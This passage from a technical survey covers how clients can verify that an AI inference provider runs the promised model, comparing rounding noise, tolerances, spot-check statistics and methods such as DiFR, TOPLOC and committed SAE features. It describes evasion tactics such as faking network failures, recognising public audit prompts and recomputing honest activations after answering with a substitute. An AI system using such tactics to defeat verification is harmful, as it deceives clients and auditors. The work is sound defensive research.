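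The check is less convenient for a language model. The server must also commit to the sums $z$, whereas Anchuri and colleagues' commitment generally records only the inputs to matrix products. Covering all 64 positions would mean reading all 200 MB of the recorded trace. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the check is exact over a finite field, but language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, so the client has to tolerate a small mismatch. A small error at one neuron can then be lost among the rounding errors of the others.

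### Settling a dispute between two servers

If two servers run the query and at least one of them is honest, the client can find a single wrong neuron with certainty while reading very little. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for this, based on an earlier method called refereed delegation. Both servers know M's weights. They list the neurons in an order that puts parents before children, and each commits to its own trace in that order. If their outputs differ, a referee, which can be the client, searches for the first neuron on which they disagree:

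1. The referee asks both servers for the entry halfway between a point where they agree and a later point where they disagree.
2. If the two entries match, the first disagreement comes later. If they differ, it is at this entry or earlier. Either way, the referee has halved the range.
3. When only two neighbouring entries remain, the servers agree on everything up to the first and disagree on the second. The referee recomputes that neuron from the agreed activations of its parents and M's weights, and accepts the server whose value matches.

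A trace of $n$ entries takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so one with $2^{30}$ entries (just over a billion) takes about 30. The 50 million recorded activations of Llama-2-7B would take about 26 rounds. Layer width affects only the last step, where the referee reads the parents of one neuron.

In the toy network, the honest trace is 1, 2, 3, 1, 5 and the substitute's is 1, 2, 3, 3, 9. The servers agree on the third entry, so the referee asks for the fourth and receives 1 and 3. M's weights give $\text{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, and the server that claimed 3 loses. (The final check printed in the paper applies φ to each product before adding them up. That would give 2 here and reject both servers, so an implementation should use the ordinary neuron formula.)

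Two traces can differ early and still match at a later neuron, for example one that ReLU sets to zero in both. A referee that compared only activations might then search the wrong half and end at a neuron whose parents the servers disagree on. Each server's value there could be correct given its own earlier errors. To prevent this, each entry of the commitment contains the activation and a hash of all earlier activations, so two entries match only if the entire traces up to that point match.

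The main drawback is that a second server has to run M too. The protocol gives no protection if both servers run the same substitute, because their results will match. It also requires two honest servers to produce numbers that are identical to the last bit. Otherwise the search will stop at the first neuron where their rounding differs, which doesn't show whether a later value is wrong.

### Adding up evidence over many queries

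A client that can't afford many checks on each answer can still catch a provider that cheats often. Suppose the server uses a substitute on a share $f$ of queries, and one path catches it on such a query with probability $p$. If the server can't tell which queries the client will test, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one rejection in $Q$ tested queries is

$$1-(1-fp)^Q.$$

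Even with $p = 1/4{,}096$, a server that cheats on every query has a 95 per cent chance of being caught within 12,270 tested queries, which is not many for a service with millions of users. If it cheats on 1 per cent of queries, the same chance of detection requires about 1.2 million tested queries.

Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low detection probability per query can be enough if a rejection leads to a severe penalty. Even a small sum may be severe enough. If cheating saves a provider a tenth of a cent per query and is detected 1 time in 4,096, a penalty of more than about $4.10 per detection makes it unprofitable on average. However, this protects customers as a group more than it protects any one of them, because a client who got a single important answer from the substitute would probably never find out.

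The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which can be false even if each test uses fresh random numbers. Suppose the server has picked one of two substitutes with equal probability, and each test catches the first half the time but never catches the second. The average detection probability is 25 per cent, for which the formula gives a 96 per cent chance of a rejection within 11 queries. The true chance is about 50 per cent, because further queries don't help if the server has picked the second substitute. A client therefore needs to know $p$ for each plausible substitute.

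Jin and colleagues warn that if a client audits blocks while fine-tuning is still running, the provider can learn from the trusted hardware's activity how often the client audits and which blocks it prefers. The provider can then move its changes to blocks that the client is less likely to check. The paper recommends that the client choose blocks only after the provider has made all its commitments, or sample uniformly if it has to audit earlier.

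A server can cheat more simply by claiming a network failure whenever it sees that the path includes a bad neuron. Anchuri and colleagues' protocol prevents this by having the client reject if the server fails to supply a requested value, but an honest server with a bad connection will then sometimes fail the test. If clients forgive such failures and repeat the query, a cheating server can avoid rejection indefinitely.

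## Telling a different model from rounding noise

An honest server can fail an exact check because the same model gives slightly different activations on different hardware. A tester therefore has to accept small mismatches, so a substitute close enough to M will also pass. The number of activations the tester must read depends on how large the substitute's differences from M are compared with the rounding noise.

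### Why the numbers differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. A neuron in Llama-2-7B adds thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits this sum among many units working in parallel. The split depends on the chip and the software.

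Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of rounding error in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*. They added 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005, which should come to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Over a whole model, such errors can change the answer. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "Yes" was 0.38 on one combination of GPU and software, 0.50 on another and 0.56 on a third.

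Rounding noise also depends on the server's workload. Servers process several customers' queries together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software arranges the sums. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect on models that turn text into lists of numbers. Varying the batch size changed an entry in these lists by at most about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. With one type of 8-bit arithmetic, entries changed by up to 0.03, because all the queries in a batch share one rounding scale and so affect one another's results.

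These errors can build up from layer to layer. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same type of GPU with versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software. The hidden states (the rows of activations that pass from block to block) differed by 1 to 5 per cent of their length. For comparison, the weights of the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B differ by 5.2 per cent on average. The two percentages measure different things, but a tester that recomputes M with the wrong software version could plausibly mistake an honest server for one running a fine-tuned copy.

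A local residual contains much less noise, because the client starts from the parents' claimed activations and repeats only one step. If the server commits to the rounded values it used, the noise comes only from the order of one sum and the rounding of its result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, this rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4 per cent. A residual of 6 per cent, the rough estimate for the Llama pair, would be 15 times larger.

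### Tolerance and the blind zone

To allow for rounding, the tester can set a tolerance, the largest mismatch it accepts. It then cannot detect changes within that tolerance (the test's blind zone), even deliberate ones.

One way to set the tolerance is to calculate the worst rounding error that could occur. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, use a standard bound for this. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most $u$, the computed sum $\hat{s}$ satisfies

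$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}.$$

For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, $\gamma$ is about 0.00024. Rounding errors partly cancel, so a bound that holds with 99.93 per cent confidence replaces $\gamma$ with about $4u\sqrt{n}$, or 0.000015. Both bounds grow with the sizes of the terms, even if the terms add up to almost zero. A fixed percentage of the activation would therefore be a poor tolerance for a neuron whose large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

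The other way is to measure the error on honest machines. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU with 50 inputs and recorded how far the results of each operation differed between machines. They multiplied the largest differences by three for safety. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

They then attacked their own tolerances. The attacker runs M but adds small errors after every operation, using an optimiser to find errors that change the answer while staying within the tolerance. For each input, they sorted the wrong answers by how close they were to winning. These are the success rates for the closest fifth:

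| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Bound with 99.93% confidence | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured on honest machines | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds also rejected none of 1,000 honest runs. But an attacker may still be able to change the answer, despite the zeros for Qwen3-8B. The attacker had to promote a randomly chosen token from the closest fifth of the vocabulary, which was typically about 18 points behind the top token in the model's raw scores. The failed attacks still closed the gap by 0.77 points on average, and by 2.05 points when the researchers tripled the thresholds. When the gap is 0.77, the second-ranked token has a little under half the top token's probability, which is common in ordinary text. A server could probably swap two such tokens without leaving the blind zone.

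### Accepting what is close

A standard property tester only has to accept objects that have the property exactly. Rounding noise keeps an honest trace from having it exactly, so the tester may reject that trace. A tolerant property tester must accept everything close to having the property and reject everything far from it, and may accept or reject anything in between.

In the string-of-zeros example, suppose that noise makes up to 1 per cent of an honest string's entries look wrong, while at least 10 per cent of a bad string's entries look wrong. The simple test reads 29 entries and rejects at the first wrong one, so it would reject an honest string up to 25 per cent of the time. The tester should instead count the wrong entries and reject only if there are too many. If it reads 61 entries and rejects when at least three are wrong, it catches the bad string 95 per cent of the time and rejects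 the honest one 2.3 per cent of the time. This takes about twice as many readings as the simple test. If noise affected 5 per cent of the honest string's entries, the tester would need roughly 300 readings.

Counting mismatches loses information about their sizes. Yao and colleagues keep some of it by comparing the distribution of mismatch sizes with the one measured on machines running the correct model. For example, they set separate thresholds for the median and 90th-percentile mismatch. A substituted model that shifts every activation slightly can then fail the test even if no single mismatch is unusual.

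### How many noisy readings a tester needs

Each reading is the mismatch at one place. Suppose an honest server's readings have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a substitute's have mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation. The tester averages $n$ independent readings and rejects if their average exceeds a threshold $t$.

The average of $n$ independent readings has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To reject an honest server with probability at most α, the tester sets

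$$t = z_\alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed number exceeds with probability α. To miss the substitute with probability at most β, the threshold must also satisfy

$$t \le \mu - z_\beta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Combining the two conditions and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \left(\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

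If both error rates are 1 per cent, $z_\alpha = z_\beta \approx 2.33$. If μ is half of σ, then $n \ge (4.65/0.5)^2 \approx 86.6$, so the tester needs 87 readings.

| Average shift μ | Readings for 5% errors | Readings for 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 11 | 22 |
| σ/2 | 44 | 87 |
| σ/10 | 1,083 | 2,165 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of readings, whereas in the noise-free test, halving the share of wrong entries only doubles it.

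The formula underestimates the number of readings needed if the readings are raw differences between activations. A substitute raises some activations and lowers others, so its differences can average out to zero. The tester can square the differences first so that they don't cancel. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the substitute adds independent differences with standard deviation σ/2. The average squared mismatch then rises from $\sigma^2$ to $1.25\sigma^2$, but squared readings also vary a lot, so the same calculation gives roughly 880 readings for 1 per cent errors, ten times as many as before.

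### Readings that share their noise

The larger problem is independence. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),$$

so $n$ readings are worth only $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. However large $n$ gets, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between readings from the same session. At that correlation, 87 readings from one session give as much information as 1.13 independent readings. If sessions are independent of one another, a tester who takes four readings per session needs about 79 sessions to match 87 independent readings. A tester who takes one reading per session needs 87 sessions, so the three extra readings per session save only about eight sessions.

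Correlation between readings can also make a test look better than it is. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting an honest server, four independent readings would reject it in 3.9 per cent of sessions. In Liu's simulation with a correlation of 0.88, the rate was 1.9 per cent. Correlated readings tend to reject the server in the same sessions, which reduces false alarms but also means that the later readings add little evidence against a substitute.

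Even readings from separate sessions may not be independent. Wimbauer and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the inference engine, the attention software and the type of GPU from a model's replies alone. With random token sampling switched off, it identified all three perfectly across 30 combinations, using as few as 113 prompts. The deviations are therefore partly a fixed property of each system, and averaging over more queries to the same server won't remove that part. In the example with μ = σ/2, if the correlation between every pair of readings were above about 0.012, the tester couldn't reach error rates of 1 per cent with any number of readings.

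The tester can remove much of this shared error by recomputing M on the same kind of system as the server. Otherwise, it has to measure the noise on every system it counts as honest and allow for the wider spread.

### Recomputing M and comparing a few activations

TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in January 2025, uses activations from the last hidden layer. Every 32 tokens, the server stores the 128 largest and their positions, packed into a polynomial to save space. The verifier runs M on the prompt and the answer, then compares its values with the stored ones.

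*DiFR* reports that TOPLOC fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation because it uses one threshold for every model. With a threshold calibrated for each model, TOPLOC's scores detected 4-bit quantisation from relatively few tokens, so the stored values seem to be good enough for detecting such deviations.

Activation-DiFR, published in November 2025, stores random combinations of all the activations instead of the largest activations. The server and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows and as many columns as there are activations. The server sends $f = Pa$, where $a$ is its list of activations for one token, and the verifier computes $\hat{f} = P\hat{a}$ from its own list $\hat{a}$. The verifier then measures the distance $\|f-\hat{f}\|$. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the server can send 8 numbers instead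 of 4,096 activations.

Token-DiFR needs no activations. A language model usually chooses its next token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the server and the verifier use the same model and random seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. Token-DiFR measures how far the claimed token's total falls below the highest total, as computed by the verifier. Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "cat", 2.3 for "dog" and −1.6 for "car". If the server claims "dog", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain, but if it claims "car", the gap is 4.0, which is almost certainly too large to be rounding.

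*DiFR* measures success by the AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from a misconfigured server scores higher than a random batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The paper's version counts only thresholds that reject at most 1 per cent of honest batches. The numbers of tokens needed for near-perfect detection were:

| Deviation | Activation-DiFR | Token-DiFR |
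|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | about 2 to 4 | within 300 |
| Stored keys and values rounded to 8 bits | about 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 1,000 to 5,000 |

In the best cases, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 using 2 tokens. By the sample-size formula, two readings are enough for 1 per cent errors only if μ is at least 3.3σ, which is plausible here because each reading combines thousands of activations. Token-DiFR's readings carry much less information because a server with a minor misconfiguration often still produces over 95 per cent of the same tokens, and each matching token gives a reading of zero.

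Noise from mixed hardware increases the data needed for detection. When the server used an A100 and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect 8-bit keys and values in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and TOPLOC needed 32. On the same hardware pair, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for that model, although it could when the server and verifier had matching systems.

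These results also depend on which servers count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to the HuggingFace Transformers library produced deviations about as large as those from 8-bit keys and values. *DiFR* excludes this library from its main set of honest systems. Including it would have widened the tolerance enough to hide some real quantisation, but a provider that uses it in good faith may now fail the test.

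Tests that compare activations can also be fooled by a server that writes the answer with a faster substitute, then runs M over the finished text and sends M's activations, which will match the verifier's. *DiFR* argues that this saves nothing because the server still has to run M. But the same paper notes that models process a finished text three to five times faster than they generate one, which is also why verification is practical. If the substitute takes a tenth of M's compute time per generated token, the total would be roughly 30 to 43 per cent of the time M would take to generate the answer. Token-DiFR prevents this by requiring the tokens themselves to be the ones M would have chosen.

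### Comparing activations with stored references

SVIP, a method Sun and colleagues published in 2024, trains a small proxy task on a model's hidden activations and uses the result to identify the model. In Liu's description, the server returns a secret projection of a hidden state on demand, after it has sent the answer. A server can therefore answer customers with a substitute and run M only when the verifier asks for a projection. Liu simulated this with 11 substitutes, and all of them passed. This follows from the set-up, because the verifier saw only activations from M.

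Liu's own method, from April 2026, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero. The server commits to the 32 largest features at every position in the text by putting them into a Merkle tree and publishing the root with the answer. The verifier then opens a few random positions.

The verifier doesn't recompute M. It has a library of 96 probes, each with reference features recorded from M on a known prompt. To calibrate each probe, Liu ran M with different number formats and GPU routines and measured how much each feature varied. The score is the average distance between the claimed and reference features, counted in these standard deviations:

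$$z = \operatorname{mean}_{j}\,\frac{|\hat{f}_j-\mu_j|}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $\hat{f}_j$ is the claimed value of feature $j$, $\mu_j$ is the reference value, and $\sigma_j$ is the honest spread. Noisier features therefore get wider tolerances.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the verifier rejects scores above 1.509. Liu set this threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of them exceeded it. If the runs are independent, the true rate of false alarms is below 2.64 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The threshold was 1.13 after the first 64 runs and rose by a third when Liu added 48 runs with other GPU routines. An honest deployed system with yet another routine could also exceed 1.509. Substitutes from other model families scored between 52 and 81, so the verifier could set the threshold well above 1.509 and still catch them. But the best of the substitutes that Liu trained to imitate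 M's features scored 4.19, so the threshold would have to stay below that to catch it too.

A more basic difficulty is that the references are specific to particular prompts. M itself would activate other features on other text, so the score seems meaningful only when the client sends one of the 96 prompts. These are public, so a server could recognise them and run M only for those, which the commitment was supposed to prevent. Liu suggests drawing the prompts from a secret, changing set, which would help as long as they look like ordinary queries.

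### Removing the noise

Cankaya argues that most of the noise isn't random at all. In his experiments, the same model and input gave identical results down to the last bit when these conditions stayed fixed:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
- the way the server divides the model among several GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

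Different cards of the same type also matched. The exceptions came from "atomic" additions, in which each unit adds its partial sum as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. He found these only in certain routines for models with integer weights. Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one such routine and identical results with another.

A server can therefore record these conditions instead of changing how it runs the model. Most of them rarely change, and recording the batch size adds only one number per step. The server also stores a hash of a late hidden state, which depends on all the computation before it. The verifier recomputes M under the recorded conditions and checks whether the hashes are equal. The tolerance is zero, so the check misses only changes too small to alter any bit of the hidden state.

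The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on a CPU. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B and a text of 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million numbers he compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on a CPU.

This would also suit a residual check, because a client that can reproduce the order in which one neuron's terms are added could set the tolerance for that neuron to zero. Two honest servers in a dispute could also produce the identical traces needed to search for their first disagreement.

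The other option is to use software that gives the same result for any batch size, so the server doesn't need to record it. According to Cankaya, an early version of such software reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. However, a verifier looking for hidden workloads loses a clue, because the activations no longer depend on how many queries the server processed together.

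Exact checks take little enough computation to be used as spot checks. Cankaya considers a provider that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. Recomputing 3,200 sequences would catch it with 96 per cent probability. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, this would take roughly 30 processors a day, including the overhead of imitating a GPU. The calculation treats the sequences as independent, although they come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent draws, and the probability of detection falls to about 5 per cent. Drawing single sequences from many batches would avoid this, but the verifier would need to know the size of each batch.

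Cankaya's program so far covers only Nvidia GPUs and models without the "mixture of experts" design, which most of the largest models use. He expects it to extend to other GPUs and designs. On the newest GPUs he tested, short texts sometimes trigger proprietary routines that he has not yet reproduced.

An exact check also depends on accurate records. A hash shows only whether two results are equal, so an unrecorded software update looks the same as a different model. When the hashes differ, the verifier has to compare the activations to see how large the difference is.

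## When the substitute is only partly different

Many plausible substitutes are closely related to M, and a test can miss them for three reasons. If every weight changes slightly, every check is slightly off, and whether any fails depends on the tolerance. If only a few weights change, most checks pass exactly, and the tester has to find one of the few that don't. If the substitute answers only some queries, or differs from M only on rare ones, most of the answers a client tests contain no evidence of the substitution.

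### Small changes to every weight

Quantisation is the standard example. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured the spacing between a weight's permitted values in the compressed model files that people download to run on their own machines. In 4-bit versions of small Qwen2.5 models, the spacing is typically 0.27 times the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix. It is 0.13 times with 5 bits and 0.06 times with 6.

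These gaps give an estimate of the residuals. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a gap, and typically by about 29 per cent of one, which comes to 8, 4 and 2 per cent of a standard deviation. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, they change a neuron's weighted sum by the same percentages of its typical size. Each extra bit halves the error, so an 8-bit copy should have residuals of about 0.4 per cent, which is as large as the biggest error that rounding to bfloat16 causes in an honest trace.

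The table shows how much the tolerance matters in this case. It assumes one check in each of 32 layers, and residuals that are normally distributed and independent across neurons.

| Tolerance (share of a typical sum) | Checks that fail, 8-bit copy | One path detects the 8-bit copy | One path detects the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8% | 4.6% | 77% | over 99.9% |
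| 1.2% | 0.27% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 1.6% | 0.006% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The test is useful for detecting 8-bit copies at a tolerance of 0.8 per cent but useless at 1.6 per cent, while the 4-bit copy fails most checks at every tolerance in the table. These are my estimates, and none of the four pairs of networks that Anchuri and colleagues compared includes a quantised copy. A tester could also do better by comparing the whole distribution of mismatches, as Yao and colleagues do, than by applying a single cut-off.

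The same calculation applies to fine-tuning. The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5 per cent, should be about as easy to tell apart as M and a 4-bit or 5-bit copy. A lighter fine-tuning that changed the weights by 0.4 per cent would be as hard to detect as an 8-bit copy. The estimate is less reliable for fine-tuning because it pushes weights in particular directions, while rounding errors are closer to random.

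A tester who sets the tolerance to zero avoids the problem but has to know exactly which weights count as M's. This is difficult when M is a quantised model. Liu and Tsai found that changing one compiler setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights in a 4-bit file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. None of the 198 popular model repositories they examined recorded the build environment that produced the file. An honest server that quantised the right original weights on another machine could therefore fail an exact check. The trusted party should publish the root for the exact file the server should run, not for the original weights.

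### Changes in a few places

Now suppose that most weights are identical to M's. Write $u_{ij}$ for the amount by which the substitute's weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ differs from M's. If the server submits the substitute's real trace, the local residual at neuron $j$ is

$$r_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j}(w_{ij}+u_{ij})\,\tilde{a}_i\Big) - \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\,\tilde{a}_i\Big).$$

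Both terms use the same claimed activations $\tilde{a}_i$. If none of the neuron's incoming weights has changed, every $u_{ij}$ is zero, so the residual is too, however wrong the claimed activations are. A neuron with unchanged weights can therefore pass even when a change upstream makes its activation differ from M's trace.

The next table applies this to a fully connected network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, assuming that every neuron with changed weights has a residual above the tolerance.

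| What differs from M | Neurons that fail the check | Neurons whose values can differ from M's | One path detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 131,072 | 131,072 | 100% |
| Layer 16 | 4,096 | 69,632 | 100% |
| The output layer | 4,096 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 10 neurons in layer 16 | 10 | 65,546 | 0.24% |
| 10 neurons in every layer | 320 | 126,986 | 7.5% |

The path test is good at detecting an edited layer or a new output layer, since it visits every layer. It is bad at detecting a few edited neurons, even though they may make half the trace wrong. A tester who recomputes M would notice ten edited neurons in layer 16 from almost any later value, provided the error is larger than the noise, but could miss a new output layer by comparing only hidden activations.

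### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trained numbers added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 524,000 numbers, 3 per cent as many as $W$. But their product generally changes all 16.8 million entries of $W$, so the adapter can make every neuron that $W$ feeds inconsistent with M.

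Whether a path meets those neurons depends on how it crosses an attention layer. Of the 8,384 numbers behind one number of a head's output at position 64, 8,192 belong to keys, so a path that picks one at random lands on a key 97.7 per cent of the time. Suppose adapters change only the queries and values, which is a common choice. Even if every changed number fails its check, one path through 32 attention layers detects the adapters with probability

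$$1-\left(\frac{8{,}192}{8{,}384}\right)^{32} \approx 0.52.$$

At position 4,096, the probability falls to about 23 per cent. It is this low because the tester chooses among the parents at random, which is easy to fix by checking one neuron fed by each weight matrix instead. Llama-2-7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 blocks, so this takes 224 checks. Any adapter that changes a whole matrix then affects at least one check, and the test detects it with near certainty if the residuals are above the tolerance.

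Liu's test on committed features rejected all 17 substitutes he tried for three models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-9B. Some substitutes had adapters of rank up to 128, but Liu put these adapters on a different model to make it imitate M's features. The results therefore don't show whether the test would detect an adapter on M itself, which would start from M's features and might stay much closer to them. Liu also doesn't claim that the test detects retraining of the whole model.

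Liu's test uses features from a single layer, layer 14 in Qwen3-1.7B, so it can't detect a substitute that differs from M only in later layers. Such a substitute has the same layer 14 features as M on the same text. Testing a late hidden state instead would cover more of the model but would still miss a replaced output layer.

An adapter may also be legitimate. In Jin and colleagues' system, a provider can fine-tune a customer's model with LoRA, and the customer can audit the work with the same guarantees as for full fine-tuning. Their tests used rank-64 adapters on the query and value matrices. The provider stores the frozen weights once and the small adapter matrices at each checkpoint, and the customer's trusted hardware recomputes blocks as before. The adapter is then part of the verified model. For the path test, the published root would also have to cover the adapter, or an honest server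 that used it would fail.

### When the changed units are scattered

Liu and Tsai calculate how many checks it takes to find a small number of changes at unknown places. In their setting, the client wants to know whether a compressed model file really comes from the published weights. A unit is a block of 256 weights, which the client can recompute and compare with the file. If $m$ of $N$ blocks are wrong and the client checks $k$ different blocks at random, the formula for sampling blocks of layers applies again, with simple limits on either side:

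$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad 1-e^{-km/N} \le P \le \frac{km}{N}.$$

The upper limit on $P$ is the expected number of wrong blocks in the sample. The lower limit follows because each draw that misses a wrong block makes the next draw more likely to find one. To detect the substitute with probability at least $1-\delta$, the client needs at least $(1-\delta)N/m$ checks, and $\ln(1/\delta)\,N/m$ are enough, so the required number grows in proportion to $N/m$.

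A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 blocks are wrong, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires between 260,000 and 810,000 checks. The exact formula gives about 800,000, or 3 per cent of the file.

Each block also needs about 800 bytes of hashes to link it to the published root, so Liu and Tsai estimate that the proof takes roughly 0.2 to 0.65 GB when 100 blocks are wrong. The client must also authenticate the original weights, which means downloading all 14 GB if the provider has published only one hash for the whole original file. Liu and Tsai conclude that a client who can recompute the whole file should do that instead of sampling.

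The same rule applies to activations, but $N$ is now the number of neurons. By my count, the large matrices of Llama-2-7B feed about 1.39 million neurons at each position in the text. If 100 of these have residuals above the tolerance, about 41,000 checks at one position give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This is a twentieth of the number needed for blocks of weights, because one check covers all 4,096 or 11,008 weights into a neuron. But unlike a check on the weights, a check on activations can find a changed weight only if the change visibly affects the activations for the query being checked.

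### Substitutes that answer only some queries

A server can also run M on most queries and an entirely different model on the rest. No single trace is then hard to judge, but most of them are honest. As before, a tested query leads to a rejection with probability $fp$, where $f$ is the share of queries that go to the substitute and $p$ is the chance of catching one of them. With $f = 0.05$ and $p = 0.9$, this is 0.045, and the number of tested queries needed for 95 per cent confidence is

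$$Q \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.045)} \approx 65.1,$$

so the client has to test 66. A perfect test with $p = 1$ would still need 59. Checking more neurons per answer therefore gains very little here, and the client should spread its effort over more answers. If the server diverts only 1 per cent of queries, the client needs 332 tests.

These numbers assume that honest traces never fail. If they fail 1 per cent of the time, an honest server has a 48 per cent chance of at least one rejection in 66 tests. The client then has to count rejections, as a tolerant tester does with noisy entries. In this example, about 170 tests are enough if the client acts after five rejections. An honest server would reach five about 3 per cent of the time, and a server that diverts 5 per cent of its queries would stay below five slightly less than 5 per cent of the time.

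The sample also has to resemble the queries that matter. A provider that reroutes requests under heavy load may divert none at night and many at noon, so a client who tests only at night would learn nothing about the noon answers. The path test has an advantage here because it works on any query, so the client can test its own ordinary traffic or a particular answer that matters. It can decide whether to test an answer after the server has committed to its trace. If 5 per cent of answers come from the substitute and the test misses a tenth of those, the chance that an accepted answer came from the substitute is about 0.5 per cent.

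### Mixing in tests that read only text

Tests on replies alone suffer more from mixing. Suppose M gives each possible reply with probabilities $P$ and the substitute with probabilities $\tilde{P}$. The service as a whole then replies with probabilities

$$(1-f)P + f\tilde{P} = P + f(\tilde{P}-P).$$

If the substitute produces only a fraction $f$ of the replies, the difference that the test has to detect is $f$ times as large as in a full swap. A test that averages noisy readings then needs about $1/f^2$ times as many samples, or roughly 25 times as many when the substitute produces 20 per cent of the replies. A test that can judge each reply separately needs only about $1/f$ times as many, or five times in this case.

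Cai and colleagues tested this combination of a close relative and a mixture. Their statistical test compared a sample of replies from the service with a sample from the reference model. When 20 per cent of the replies came from an 8-bit copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5 per cent of the time. The copy's replies barely differ from the reference model's, as their text classifiers had shown, and the difference is even harder to detect when only a fifth of the replies come from the copy. Cai and colleagues also consider log-probabilities (the scores behind each token) and trusted hardware, both of which require more cooperation from the provider than text alone.

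Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service with an authentic copy of the model that the auditor runs locally. If both behave identically, the service's reply to a prompt is equally likely to take any rank among the local model's replies, so an uneven spread of ranks is evidence of a substitute. They report that the test detects substitutes more reliably than earlier methods with the same number of queries, including when the substitute is a quantised or harmfully fine-tuned model. Their queries also avoid recognisable patterns, which makes it harder for a provider to treat the audit differently from ordinary traffic. Miao and colleagues try to estimate the share of requests diverted to a substitute from the frequencies of replies, which would be more useful to a client than evidence only that some substitution occurred.

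*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests 165 models by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. With about 120 queries, the test has an equal error rate of 10.6 per cent, meaning that it wrongly rejects 10.6 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. The full set of prompts lowers this to 7.3 per cent. However, the impostors were other models from the list, not quantised copies of the model under test. The model with the most similar answers belonged to the same documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance, so a substitute from M's own family is probably harder to detect than the average impostor.

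Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and 10 pairs differed by more than his range for impostors. Some providers may have run altered models, or differences in how they served the same model may have affected the replies. He cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave replies that were statistically incompatible with the vendor's weights. Neither result shows which part of a model, if any, differed. A client would need the trace or the provider's records to find out.

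### Models that differ only on rare inputs

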